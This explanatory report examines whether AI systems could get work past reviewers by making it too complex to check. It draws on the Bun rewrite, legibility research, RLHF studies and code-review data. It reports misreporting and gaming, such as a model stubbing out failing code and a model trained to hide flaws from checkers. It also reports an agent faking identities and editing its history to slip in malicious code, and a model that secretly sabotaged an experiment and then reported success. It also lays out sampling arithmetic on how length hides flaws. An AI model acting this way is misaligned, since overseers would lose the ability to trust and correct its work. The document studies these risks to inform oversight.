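# Can AI systems pass review by making their work too complex to check?

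## What does it mean for work to be too complex to check?

AI systems write computer programs, mathematical proofs and plans of action. The overseer is the person, model or institution that decides whether to accept this work. Review works as long as the overseer can follow the work. When the work is too complex to follow, the overseer misses honest mistakes and can miss deliberate flaws too. A system that gains whenever its work is accepted could then do better by making that work harder to follow. AI safety researchers raised this worry in the 2010s, when it was mostly hypothetical. Part of this worry is now real, because software projects accept changes that no single person has read.

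Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days in May 2026. (Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.) At the peak, the copies produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Other copies reviewed every line, seeing only the change and not the writer's reasoning, with instructions to assume the change was wrong. The result added 1,009,272 lines and passed every test in Bun's suite on six platforms. On Debian Linux alone, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and merged the change.

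Sumner reports reading "a lot of the code" next to the old version. Reading all of it at ten lines a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 210 working days. Liu (2026), a critic of the rewrite, objected that no human had read the whole code base and that Claude reviewing Claude made a closed loop. There were nineteen known regressions, cases where something that used to work had stopped working. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for instance, an "assert" check runs in every build of the program. The Rust translation used a check that the compiler deletes from the release build, along with any code inside its brackets. In one place that code included an instruction the program needed, so the error appeared in the release build but not in developers' own builds.

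The team fixed all nineteen. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, and Bun (2026) released it in August as version 1.4. The decision to merge may well have been right, but it didn't rest on anyone having followed the whole change.

### Three reasons why work is hard to check

Work can be too complex to check because the problem is hard, because training gave the model a convoluted style, or because the author made it complex to avoid scrutiny.

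Bun is mostly a case of a hard, or at least very big, problem. The translation was mechanical, and Sumner says that anyone who understood the old code can understand the new. A reviewer could follow any part of it, but there was too much to check.

A model can develop a convoluted style without anyone intending it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only the correct final answer. Accuracy rose, but the written solutions became less like anything a person would write, and people under time pressure found them hard to evaluate. The reward didn't depend on readability, so nothing in training preserved it.

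Complexity is chosen only when the author benefits from confusing the reviewer. The same researchers also rewarded a model for wrong solutions that convinced a checker. Over the rounds of training, the flaws in its solutions grew subtler, and human judges got worse at spotting them. This is good evidence that a model can learn to mislead a reviewer when training rewards it for doing so, but much weaker evidence about models without that training.

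The causes can be hard to tell apart. During the Bun rewrite, Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, and Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. It also began to attach "suspiciously long" comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable. Sumner told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behavior stopped within hours. The comments could have been a habit left over from training or a way of getting past the reviewers, and they would look the same either way. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A hard problem calls for more reviewing time or smaller pieces, and a bad habit calls for different training. Evasion gives the overseer a reason to distrust everything else the author has written.

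### Essential and accidental complexity

Software engineers have older terms for part of this. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) followed Aristotle in dividing the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties are inherent in what the program has to do, while accidental difficulties arise in producing software today but are not inherent in it. For example, early programmers had to think about bits, registers and branches, and high-level languages removed most of that work without changing what the programs were for.

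Bun has examples of both accidental and essential complexity. A program must free memory it no longer needs. In Zig, the programmer writes that cleanup at each place where it might be necessary, while in Rust the compiler mostly inserts it. The cleanup instructions were therefore accidental complexity. But Bun must also follow the strict memory rules of JavaScriptCore, the Safari browser's JavaScript engine. Brooks calls this kind of complexity conformity and counts it as essential. He argues that redesigning the software alone cannot remove it, even though it may be arbitrary.

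Reviewers can object to unnecessary complexity, meaning complexity the author could have left out while the work still did everything it was asked to do. This is a narrower idea than Brooks's accidents, which also include complexity that comes from the programming language. For example, a Zig programmer writes out cleanup by hand because of how the language works, and a reviewer can hardly hold that against them.

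Brooks also pointed out that eliminating accidental tasks could not bring a tenfold gain unless they made up more than nine tenths of all effort. The same arithmetic applies to review. The excess in a piece of work is the share that a simpler equivalent version shows to be removable. If the excess is half, cutting it doubles how much of the work a reviewer can get through. A tenfold gain requires an excess of nine tenths. Nobody has shown that half of Bun's million lines are excess, but even if they were, the reviewer would still face half a million.

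### The two errors of a reviewer

Legibility is how easily a reader can tell whether a piece of work is correct. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this from explaining how the author arrived at the answer. A solution can be easy to verify even when the thinking behind it is obscure. Legibility also depends on who is reading. People who must maintain code for years need more from it than people who want to use it next week. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a contributor to the programming language OCaml defends a large AI-written change to its compiler. The contributor wrote none of the code, but reports being able to follow it and says that all tests pass. People on the project's side worried about the burden of maintaining it and the lack of a clear policy on AI-assisted contributions.

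An overseer can go wrong by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. In the theory of proof systems, the party that produces a solution is the prover, and the party that judges it, usually the weaker of the two, is the verifier. A verifier is complete if it accepts correct work and sound if it rejects incorrect work, even when the prover wrote that work to convince it. Kirchner and colleagues set out a strict version of soundness that has to hold against every prover of the same model family on every problem, so a verifier that catches nearly all honest mistakes may still fail badly by that standard.

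Either property is easy to get alone. An overseer can avoid turning away good work by accepting everything, or avoid letting in bad work by rejecting everything. It is hard to have both, and reviewers under pressure tend to give up some completeness. Brasil (2026), in *When I reject AI code even if it works*, rejects working code when the change is bigger than the problem, or when Brasil cannot explain the approach in their own words. In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a discussion among users of the Julia language, a maintainer closes an AI-written change of 20,000 lines, complains of "fake tests", and asks for small separate changes instead. Rejecting the whole change probably meant losing some useful code, though it's hard to blame anyone for that.

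### What a sample of steps can catch

Suppose an argument has 40 steps, one of them wrong, and the overseer has time to check 20, picked at random. The chance that the sample includes the wrong step is 20/40, or 50%. If the argument has 400 steps and the overseer can still check only 20, the chance drops to 20/400, or 5%. This is true even if the flaw is no subtler and the 360 extra steps are all correct and routine. In general, checking *k* of *n* steps at random finds a lone flaw with probability *k*/*n*.

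This calculation assumes that there is exactly one flaw, that nothing indicates where it is, and that the reviewer can judge each step by itself. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and depending on which one is, the result may be too high or too low.

Careless work usually has more than one flaw. If mistakes occur at a steady rate, the argument that is ten times as long has ten of them, and a reviewer who samples 20 of its 400 steps has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one. That is not far below the original 50%, though a reviewer who finds one flaw still has nine left to find. Length therefore does little to hide that work is careless, but it is much more effective at hiding a single flaw in otherwise correct work, which is roughly what one would expect from a deliberate attempt.

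Knowing where flaws are likely to be improves a reviewer's odds. If experience narrows the search to 40 suspicious steps among the 400, and the flaw is among them, 20 checks again have a 50% chance of finding it. But an author who knows where reviewers look can put the flaw somewhere else, and then an expert who focuses on the suspicious steps may miss it. Checking 20 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the flaw wherever it is.

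The assumption that each step stands alone is the least reliable one for software. Brooks observed that most parts of a program interact nonlinearly, so the complexity of the whole grows faster than its size. Suppose two steps are harmless alone but create a flaw together, and a reviewer who samples 20 steps notices it only if both are in the sample. With 40 steps, the chance is (20 × 19)/(40 × 39), about 24%. With 400 steps, it is (20 × 19)/(400 × 399), about 0.24%. Making the work ten times longer makes detection about a hundred times less likely. Bun's missing instruction was a flaw of this type. The instruction and the check around it were both correct, but the release build deleted them.

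*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making up for poor odds of detection during training with a heavier penalty, a negative reward inversely proportional to the chance of catching the forbidden action. If a hidden flaw earns one point when it gets through, the penalty has to exceed one point at 50% detection before hiding flaws becomes a losing strategy. At 5% it has to exceed 19 points, and for the two-step flaw in 400 steps, 419. The idea needs a detection method that works at least occasionally, and somebody has to know roughly how often it works. The penalty also deters only an agent that knows it is doing something forbidden, though an agent that made the same error in good faith would lose just as many points.

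### Code, proofs and plans

How much it matters that nobody can follow a piece of work depends on what else can stand in for reading it.

Anyone can run code without understanding it, but tests only cover situations that somebody thought to include. Bun's suite included memory-leak tests and stress tests that used up every network socket on the machine, so Liu's argument that passing tests provide no evidence about error handling, behavior under stress, or what happens when several processes run at once is too sweeping for Bun. Still, the suite passed even though the translation had left a placeholder where the old code had a larger value, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects ran into the limit. Running a program also doesn't show that anyone needed it. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes AI-written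 changes to the open-source project Apache DataFusion that are "correct" (Lamb's quotation marks) but solve the wrong problem or patch a symptom.

Nobody can run an ordinary mathematical proof as they would a program, but its author can write it as a formal proof, in a language such as Lean that lets software check every step. The software checks a 400-step proof as reliably as a 40-step one. A person still has to read the specification, which is the precise statement of what the proof should establish. The specification is usually much shorter than the proof, but the software will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

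Plans are harder to check. Imagine that an AI system proposes a new way to run a national power grid. The only complete test is to carry out the plan, and by then it is too late to reject it. Simulations and small trials can test parts of it. For the rest, the overseer has to rely on an argument about consequences, written in ordinary language, whose steps depend on one another. Kirchner and colleagues accept that in informal domains neither people nor models can be perfectly complete or sound. An overseer who rejects every plan they can't follow will avoid some disasters, but will also lose the good ideas that nobody else would have had, which may have been the reason for asking a capable system.

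### Where the worry comes from

Early work on supervising AI raised a similar problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent, B, that rewards another agent, A, for its output and wants those rewards to reflect what B really values. This is difficult even when B is smarter than A. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who posed the problem, gave the example of an overseer that wants original art but cannot tell it from plagiarism. The artist knows where the picture came from, but the overseer can't work that out from the picture through good taste alone.

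Work becomes harder to check when the system is more capable than its overseer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It proposes building a training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems, and shows that this works on algorithmic tasks. Such tasks divide into separate pieces more easily than most plans do, so the result doesn't establish whether the method works when the steps interact. In debate, which Kirchner and colleagues trace to Irving and others in 2018, two AI systems argue before a human judge, so each has a reason to expose what the other is hiding. Debate has difficulty with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain a flaw neither side can efficiently locate.

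*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) assumed that superhuman models will behave in complex ways that people cannot fully understand. In its experiments, strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels outperformed the supervisor. This offers some hope of training a model well without being able to check its hardest work, but an overseer would still not know whether to accept a particular piece of work. Kirchner and colleagues addressed that problem by training the stronger model to write solutions that a weaker one could check.

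## Do AI models make their work needlessly complex, and on purpose?

AI-written code is often more complex than it needs to be, most likely because training rewards code that works but does little to reward simplicity. Nobody has documented a model complicating its work to get it past a reviewer, although hardly anyone seems to have looked for this directly.

### How much of the complexity is unnecessary?

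The clearest example is very small. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares six ways of organizing a model's work on short Python exercises. One exercise is to find the largest element of a list, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solved it under all six arrangements. Under three, it returned the same two lines, which call Python's built-in maximum function. Under the other three, it returned the same ten lines, with type checks, a guard against empty lists and a hand-written loop. Eight of those ten lines are excess unless somebody wanted the checks and the guard. The difference came from how the model's work was organized. The model could evidently write the short version, and both versions were correct, so it had no flaw to hide.

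In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) measured how complexity changed when whole projects took up Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, since whole projects have no two-line version to compare against. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects with a Cursor configuration file, found 806 that had adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Active projects grow more complex anyway, so a plain before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. They therefore used a difference-in-differences design. From the data on projects without Cursor, and on adopters before they adopted it, they predicted how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. They counted the difference between the prediction and what actually happened as Cursor's effect.

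After adoption, complexity was 41.6% higher than predicted, and an automated code checker raised 30.3% more warnings. (The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as about 25%, which doesn't match its table of results.) Both increases lasted, while a burst of faster coding faded after two months. But complexity here is a total score for how hard the whole code base is to follow, so it rises as a project grows. A second statistical model, which tracked size from month to month, left about 9% extra complexity that size did not explain.

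He and colleagues regard that 9% as strong evidence that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex than human code. One of their checks supports this, finding larger effects in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the changes. But some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, and code that handles more unusual cases is also harder to follow. Nobody wrote simpler versions of these projects to see how much complexity could be removed, so we don't know how much of the 9% is unnecessary.

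An average increase of 9% in complexity would also do little to hide a flaw. If it means 9% more steps to check, a reviewer who had a 50% chance of catching a single flaw by sampling would still have about a 46% chance. However, the added complexity could be far greater than average in a few places.

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, make the stronger claim that more capable models write more bloated code. They looked for "code smells", patterns such as overlong functions that may work but make a program hard to maintain. Five models each made one attempt at 90 competition problems. An automated checker flagged 1 overlong function in human solutions to the same problems, compared with 11 from the largest model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, 7 from its 30B sibling, 5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and none from Llama 3.3. These counts are small, and Llama's zero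 doesn't show that it writes better code, because, as Zhu and colleagues note, the smaller models often failed before writing enough code to trigger the checker.

In their other experiment, a team of agents built on Qwen3-Coder 480B wrote five applications, each in four versions with more and more features. Across those 20 programs, the number of lines and the number of architectural smells (bad dependencies between large parts of a program) had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Zhu and colleagues call this a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law", which seems too strong because they counted smells per program, not per line. If every program had one smell per 500 lines, the correlation would be perfect, but long programs would be no worse, line for line, than short ones. All 20 programs also came from one model, so the 0.94 can't support a comparison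 between models.

However, newer evidence links greater capability to more maintainable code. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, then tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. But Kadam also cites a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and their code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-maintained Python projects. Comparisons with human code have had mixed results, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Unnecessary complexity is common in AI code, but it does not seem to be an inevitable result of greater capability.

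### How training could produce it by accident

Models first learn to program from code that people wrote, some of which is bad. Velasco, Rodríguez-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) write in *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* that models often reproduce poor coding practices, and that researchers still lack a clear understanding of how and when this happens.

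Later in training, a model typically writes many programs and earns a reward for those that pass a set of tests. As with the OpenAI model rewarded only for correct answers in mathematics, this reward does not depend on readability, and it may even favor ten lines over two. Suppose an extra guard makes one program in a hundred pass when it would otherwise fail, and has no effect on the other 99. A model gains by adding the guard everywhere, because the useless copies do not lower its reward. He and colleagues suggest that something like this caused the complexity they measured, though they did not test it.

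Some training methods lengthen wrong answers in particular. Kadam describes such a bias in GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training models on problems with checkable answers. In its original form, GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over the answer's length. A penalty of 1 is 0.01 per word in a 100-word answer, but only 0.001 per word in a 1,000-word answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Nobody intended this bias, and it doesn't require the model to detect that its answer is wrong.

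Training on human approval adds another pressure toward length. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. Kadam cites a study in which most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The explanation is plausible, but these findings concern length in ordinary text, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether models that reason at length also write longer code.

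### Did training on approval teach models to mislead?

Length is a fairly harmless way to please a rater, but a model might also learn to look right when it is wrong, which would be more serious. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show this happening without anyone intending it, using models that were small even for 2024.

For the programming half of the study, the researchers recruited ten students with Python experience. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. In a pilot, students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore trained the model with a crude imitation of these reviewers, rewarding it when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

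After this training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the share that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 29.6% of its programs before training and 47.9% after. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

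The incorrect programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately) and more complicated branching. In one example, the original model put its mistake in a short function where it was easy to find, while the trained model wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper functions. The students gave up following the logic and relied on tests, which the program passed.

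The programming model learned to pass simple tests, its code got harder to read along the way, and the two changes together fooled the students. In a sense, complexity did defeat review. But training could not have favored tangled code for confusing people, because no reader took part in it and the reward didn't depend on whether anyone could follow the code. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the full set of tests, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

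Even the unintended effect may be smaller than it appears. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the study's other half, where models answered questions about long stories. They found that the training setup had shortened the stories so much that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story. Such training can't teach a model to answer correctly, so it may teach it to be persuasive instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the misleading pattern disappeared. They repeated only one of the two question-answering setups and did not repeat the human study.

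They did not rerun the programming experiment either, but they found that its setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (word fragments). A model that loses reward when its program exceeds the limit has a reason to write dense code, which is hard to read. In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming effect. The original team replied there, defending cutting off text as common practice and still describing the deception as unintended. The rise in the students' errors is probably real, but it is weak evidence about how models behave after competent training.

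### What models do when they cheat

Models break rules, and some have hidden what they did. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat at consistently higher rates. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and none of the common methods it lists involves making work hard to follow.

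The closest incident to the concern in this report's title happened in July 2026, when an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and UK AISI was testing it with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI describes false identities and social pressure, and does not mention complexity as part of the attempt. It is also not certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

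Covert sabotage can be very simple. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file that the experiment depended on with one full of zeros, so the experiment finished normally but did nothing. Gemini reported success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked about it directly. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Across 220 runs of eleven other models, there was one case of secret interference.

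Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would provoke this kind of behavior, and Gemini said it suspected it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The method is more informative because it didn't depend on complexity. Anyone who opened the file could have seen that it was full of zeros, so Gemini only needed nobody to look. A large or convoluted change might have attracted attention.

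Other searches for sabotage have found none. UK AISI reports that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues confirmed no cases in four advanced models working as coding assistants. These results are only partly reassuring, because testers would have recorded a run as clean if the model had made its sabotage too complicated for them to recognize. Experiments have successfully trained models to hide flaws, but they don't test whether models are inclined to do so without that training.

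### What would show intent?

Lynch and colleagues distinguish mistakes from deliberate acts by looking at what a model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote while reasoning, and how its behavior changed when the scenario changed. In the sabotage case, Gemini wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it should "intervene subtly". If a model wrote a similar note about confusing a reviewer, that would be strong evidence that it had made its work complex for that purpose.

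The absence of such a note would be much weaker evidence. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and that when asked afterwards they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. A model's beliefs are also hard to establish. In incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude reached real systems during security tests after being told, wrongly, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Experiments on the complexity itself would therefore help.

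If a model's work became more complex when it expected a review, this would show that the model adapts to its audience, but not why. It might add error checks and comments because reviewers tend to like thorough work. An experimenter could help separate thoroughness from evasion by also varying whether the model has something to hide. For example, some tasks could be impossible, so that the model must either admit failure or submit something that doesn't work. Suppose that expecting a review lengthens sound programs from 100 lines to 120, and programs that the model knows to be broken from 100 lines to 160. Thoroughness could account for 20 of the 60 extra lines in the broken programs. The other 40 might be evasion or honest attempts at a repair, and someone would have to read them to find out.

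If the work were equally complex with and without a reviewer, that would be evidence against a tactic the model uses only when someone is watching, but the complexity could still be a habit from training. A model may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, though it would be cheap to run.

**Evidence on whether complexity clusters around flaws is partial and conflicting.** Zhu and colleagues found more overlong functions in the failed solutions of the larger models, and interpreted them as signs of a serious attempt at a hard problem. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) compares correct and incorrect programs from several models and finds that the difference in code smells varies widely between models. One model's incorrect programs had fewer smells than its correct ones.

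Even a consistent link between complexity and flaws would have innocent explanations. Hard problems produce both long programs and mistakes, so a fair test would compare correct and incorrect attempts by the same model at the same problem. A human or AI programmer who doesn't understand a step is also likely to write convoluted code there and get it wrong. Review can create the pattern too. If reviewers catch most flaws in simple code and miss most flaws in tangled code, the surviving flaws will be concentrated in tangled code even if the author scattered them at random. The test therefore has to use work that nobody has reviewed yet and flaws that the model knew about. Finding no link wouldn't clear a model either, as Gemini's file of zeros shows.

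**Can the model write a simpler version when asked?** Several groups have tested this, though not to study intent. When Kadam asked models for better-quality code, the code's complexity hardly changed and the number of warnings rose. In the benchmark where agents extend their own programs, quality instructions made the early versions cleaner but did not slow the later decline. When Zhu and colleagues tried a more structured prompt, the number of overlong functions from Qwen3-Coder 480B rose from 11 to 13. That prompt was a poor test of simplicity, however, because it never asked for short functions and it told the model to put its core logic in a single function.

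Asking a model for the shortest version of its own finished program that does the same job is a better test of needless complexity than a general request for good code. If the model succeeds, the difference in length measures the excess and shows that the model could have avoided it. It doesn't show why the model wrote the longer version. GPT-4o mini could write the two-line solution, but under some arrangements it wrote ten lines with nothing to gain. If the model fails, the problem may need the length, the model may lack the skill, or it may be holding back. Stronger evidence of intent would be a model that readily simplifies all of its work except the part containing a flaw it knows about.

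## How much AI-written code can people review?

A careful reviewer gets through a few hundred lines of code an hour, and a team of AI agents can write that many in less than a minute. People did not read all code even before AI agents arrived, and most reviewers now report more to review. Flawed work can therefore get through unread even if no one tried to make it hard to read.

### How code review works

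On GitHub, a developer who wants to change a program opens a pull request. It shows the lines to add and remove, and a description of what the change does and why. The project's tests usually run automatically. Other developers read the change, ask questions and request corrections, until a maintainer merges it into the program or closes the pull request. An AI agent can now write the code and the description, and other AI agents can post the review comments.

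Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that reviews of human-written code are also often brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals. Reviewers partly make up for this by judging the code's author. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* and found that 77.9% consider the author's track record when deciding how far to trust a human-written change, and 72.5% consider how well the author knows that part of the program.

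These shortcuts are sensible, but they work less well when an agent wrote the code, because the person who asked for the change may never have looked at that part of the program. When reviewing AI-written changes, 57.5% of respondents consider the expertise of the person who prompted the agent, and 32.3% consider the reputation of the AI tool.

### How fast can people read code?

The usual figures come from a study of code reviews at Cisco in the 2000s, published by a company that sells review software. According to CM Crossroads, the study recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, at a rate below 500 lines an hour. Dr. Dobb's reports that engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and became much less effective after about an hour, when they got tired. They found roughly 15 defects an hour.

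The limit on size is probably a limit on time. The study measured effectiveness by the number of defects reviewers found per line of code, and the software developer Conley notes that the results fit a reviewer who finds defects at a steady rate for about an hour and then slows down. If this reviewer finds 15 defects in an hour, that is 75 per thousand lines in a 200-line change, but only 15 per thousand in a 1,000-line change. The reviewer found the same number of defects both times, but probably missed far more in the longer change. Splitting that change into five pieces won't help unless somebody also spends an hour on each.

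The study observed ordinary reviews, so it can't establish that slowing down makes people find more problems. Some reviewers may have gone quickly because the code was simple and had little wrong with it. Still, even if people can review code well at twice the recommended rate, they would read only about a thousand lines an hour, while Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute at the peak of the Bun rewrite.

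People also review code less reliably as it becomes more complex. In an experiment reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code, whether the revision was correct, and whether a label attributed it to a human or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

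This experiment is more direct evidence that complexity helps bad work pass human review than the study by Wen and colleagues, because the researchers set the complexity themselves. In the Wen study, the model's programs became harder to read and better at passing simple tests at the same time. But participants in this experiment judged a small revision that they could accept with one click, and the effect may differ for a large pull request. The experiment also doesn't test whether an author would gain by padding a simple change, which might just make the reviewer suspicious.

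### How much AI-written code goes unreviewed?

Duma and colleagues looked at 33,596 AI-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of the rest, AI agents alone reviewed 58.8%, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and both reviewed 31.1%. People therefore took part in a recorded review of only about 16% of all the pull requests.

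The true amount of human review could be higher or lower than this. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues could not tell these silent reviews from no review. Their count also includes changes that nobody merged, and closing a bad change unread does the program no harm. But they counted a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, although it may have taken only a few seconds.

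In projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. They left no comment on most changes of either kind, so they did not neglect AI-written code in particular. But about 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. An instruction shows that somebody was involved, but not that they had evaluated the code.

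Newer data are more encouraging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked only merged changes in projects over time. The share of AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. Duma and colleagues used a dataset first published in 2025, so their figures may largely describe the earlier period.

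But for 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones; otherwise they get less. The developer didn't write the code and may notice things that its author would miss, but usually wants the change merged. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite trend, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. It is not yet clear whether human oversight of AI-written code is getting stronger or weaker.

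### Can reviewers trust the description?

A reviewer who can't read all the code can still read the description, but this could mislead them if the two don't match. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored the match in 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. The score combined three simple signals: whether the description's length fitted the amount of code changed, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) badly mismatched the code.

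The score is crude. When the researchers checked 600 pull requests by hand, they found that about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false alarms and that it missed about 45% of the real ones. If those error rates held throughout, the true share would be about 2.4%, but this correction is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample.

The researchers classified 432 partial or complete mismatches between descriptions and code by hand. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description that claimed a change the code didn't contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. Omissions are probably more dangerous, because a reviewer can look for a promised change and see that it is missing, but has no reason to look for an unmentioned change when relying on the description.

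Maintainers accepted only 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, which seems to suggest that reviewers usually notice the mismatch. However, GitHub Copilot alone produced 234 of the 406 badly mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted just 3.4% of Copilot's. Many of these may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for markers of work in progress. Rejecting an empty change takes little skill.

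In the same data, the gap is much smaller for the other four agents. Maintainers accepted 107 of the 172 badly mismatched pull requests, or 62%, compared with about 82% of the rest. Some of the 107 must have been false alarms, and others may have contained good code with a careless description. Mismatches do seem to make acceptance less likely, since Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance after accounting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But a bad description often doesn't prevent a merge. Nothing in the study suggests that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

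### What do reviewers do when they can't check everything?

In the survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. They also said they hold AI-written changes to a higher standard. In the table, a refactor is a change that reorganizes code without altering what it does.

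| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to accept a refactor that passes its tests, without further explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Most often approve because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Most often approve because they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Typically block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

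These are mostly good habits, but they take up reviewers' time. Tests run by themselves, but a reviewer has to reason through the critical cases, and reviewers report needing to do more of this just as more changes arrive. The submitter may have spent only a few minutes on the change. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when the submitter hasn't explained the change, tested it and taken responsibility for it. Some projects have adopted rules to push this work back onto submitters.

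It isn't clear how closely reviewers' behavior matches their survey answers. The survey always asked about human-written changes first, and the question about accepting changes that pass their tests was worded differently for AI-written ones, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps in those answers as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship. In the experiment with 385 participants, labeling a revision as AI-written had no supported effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that maintainers merge AI-written changes several times faster than human-written ones and discuss them less, even for the same number of lines. Reviewers may be examining fewer AI-written changes closely but applying stricter standards to those they do.

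In the survey, about half of the respondents (51.0%) said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change if it was very large and not broken into parts, and 64.9% said the same about vague descriptions. If they do what they say, very large changes will often wait in the review queue. An author trying to get a change accepted would do better with one that looks manageable and has a clear description.

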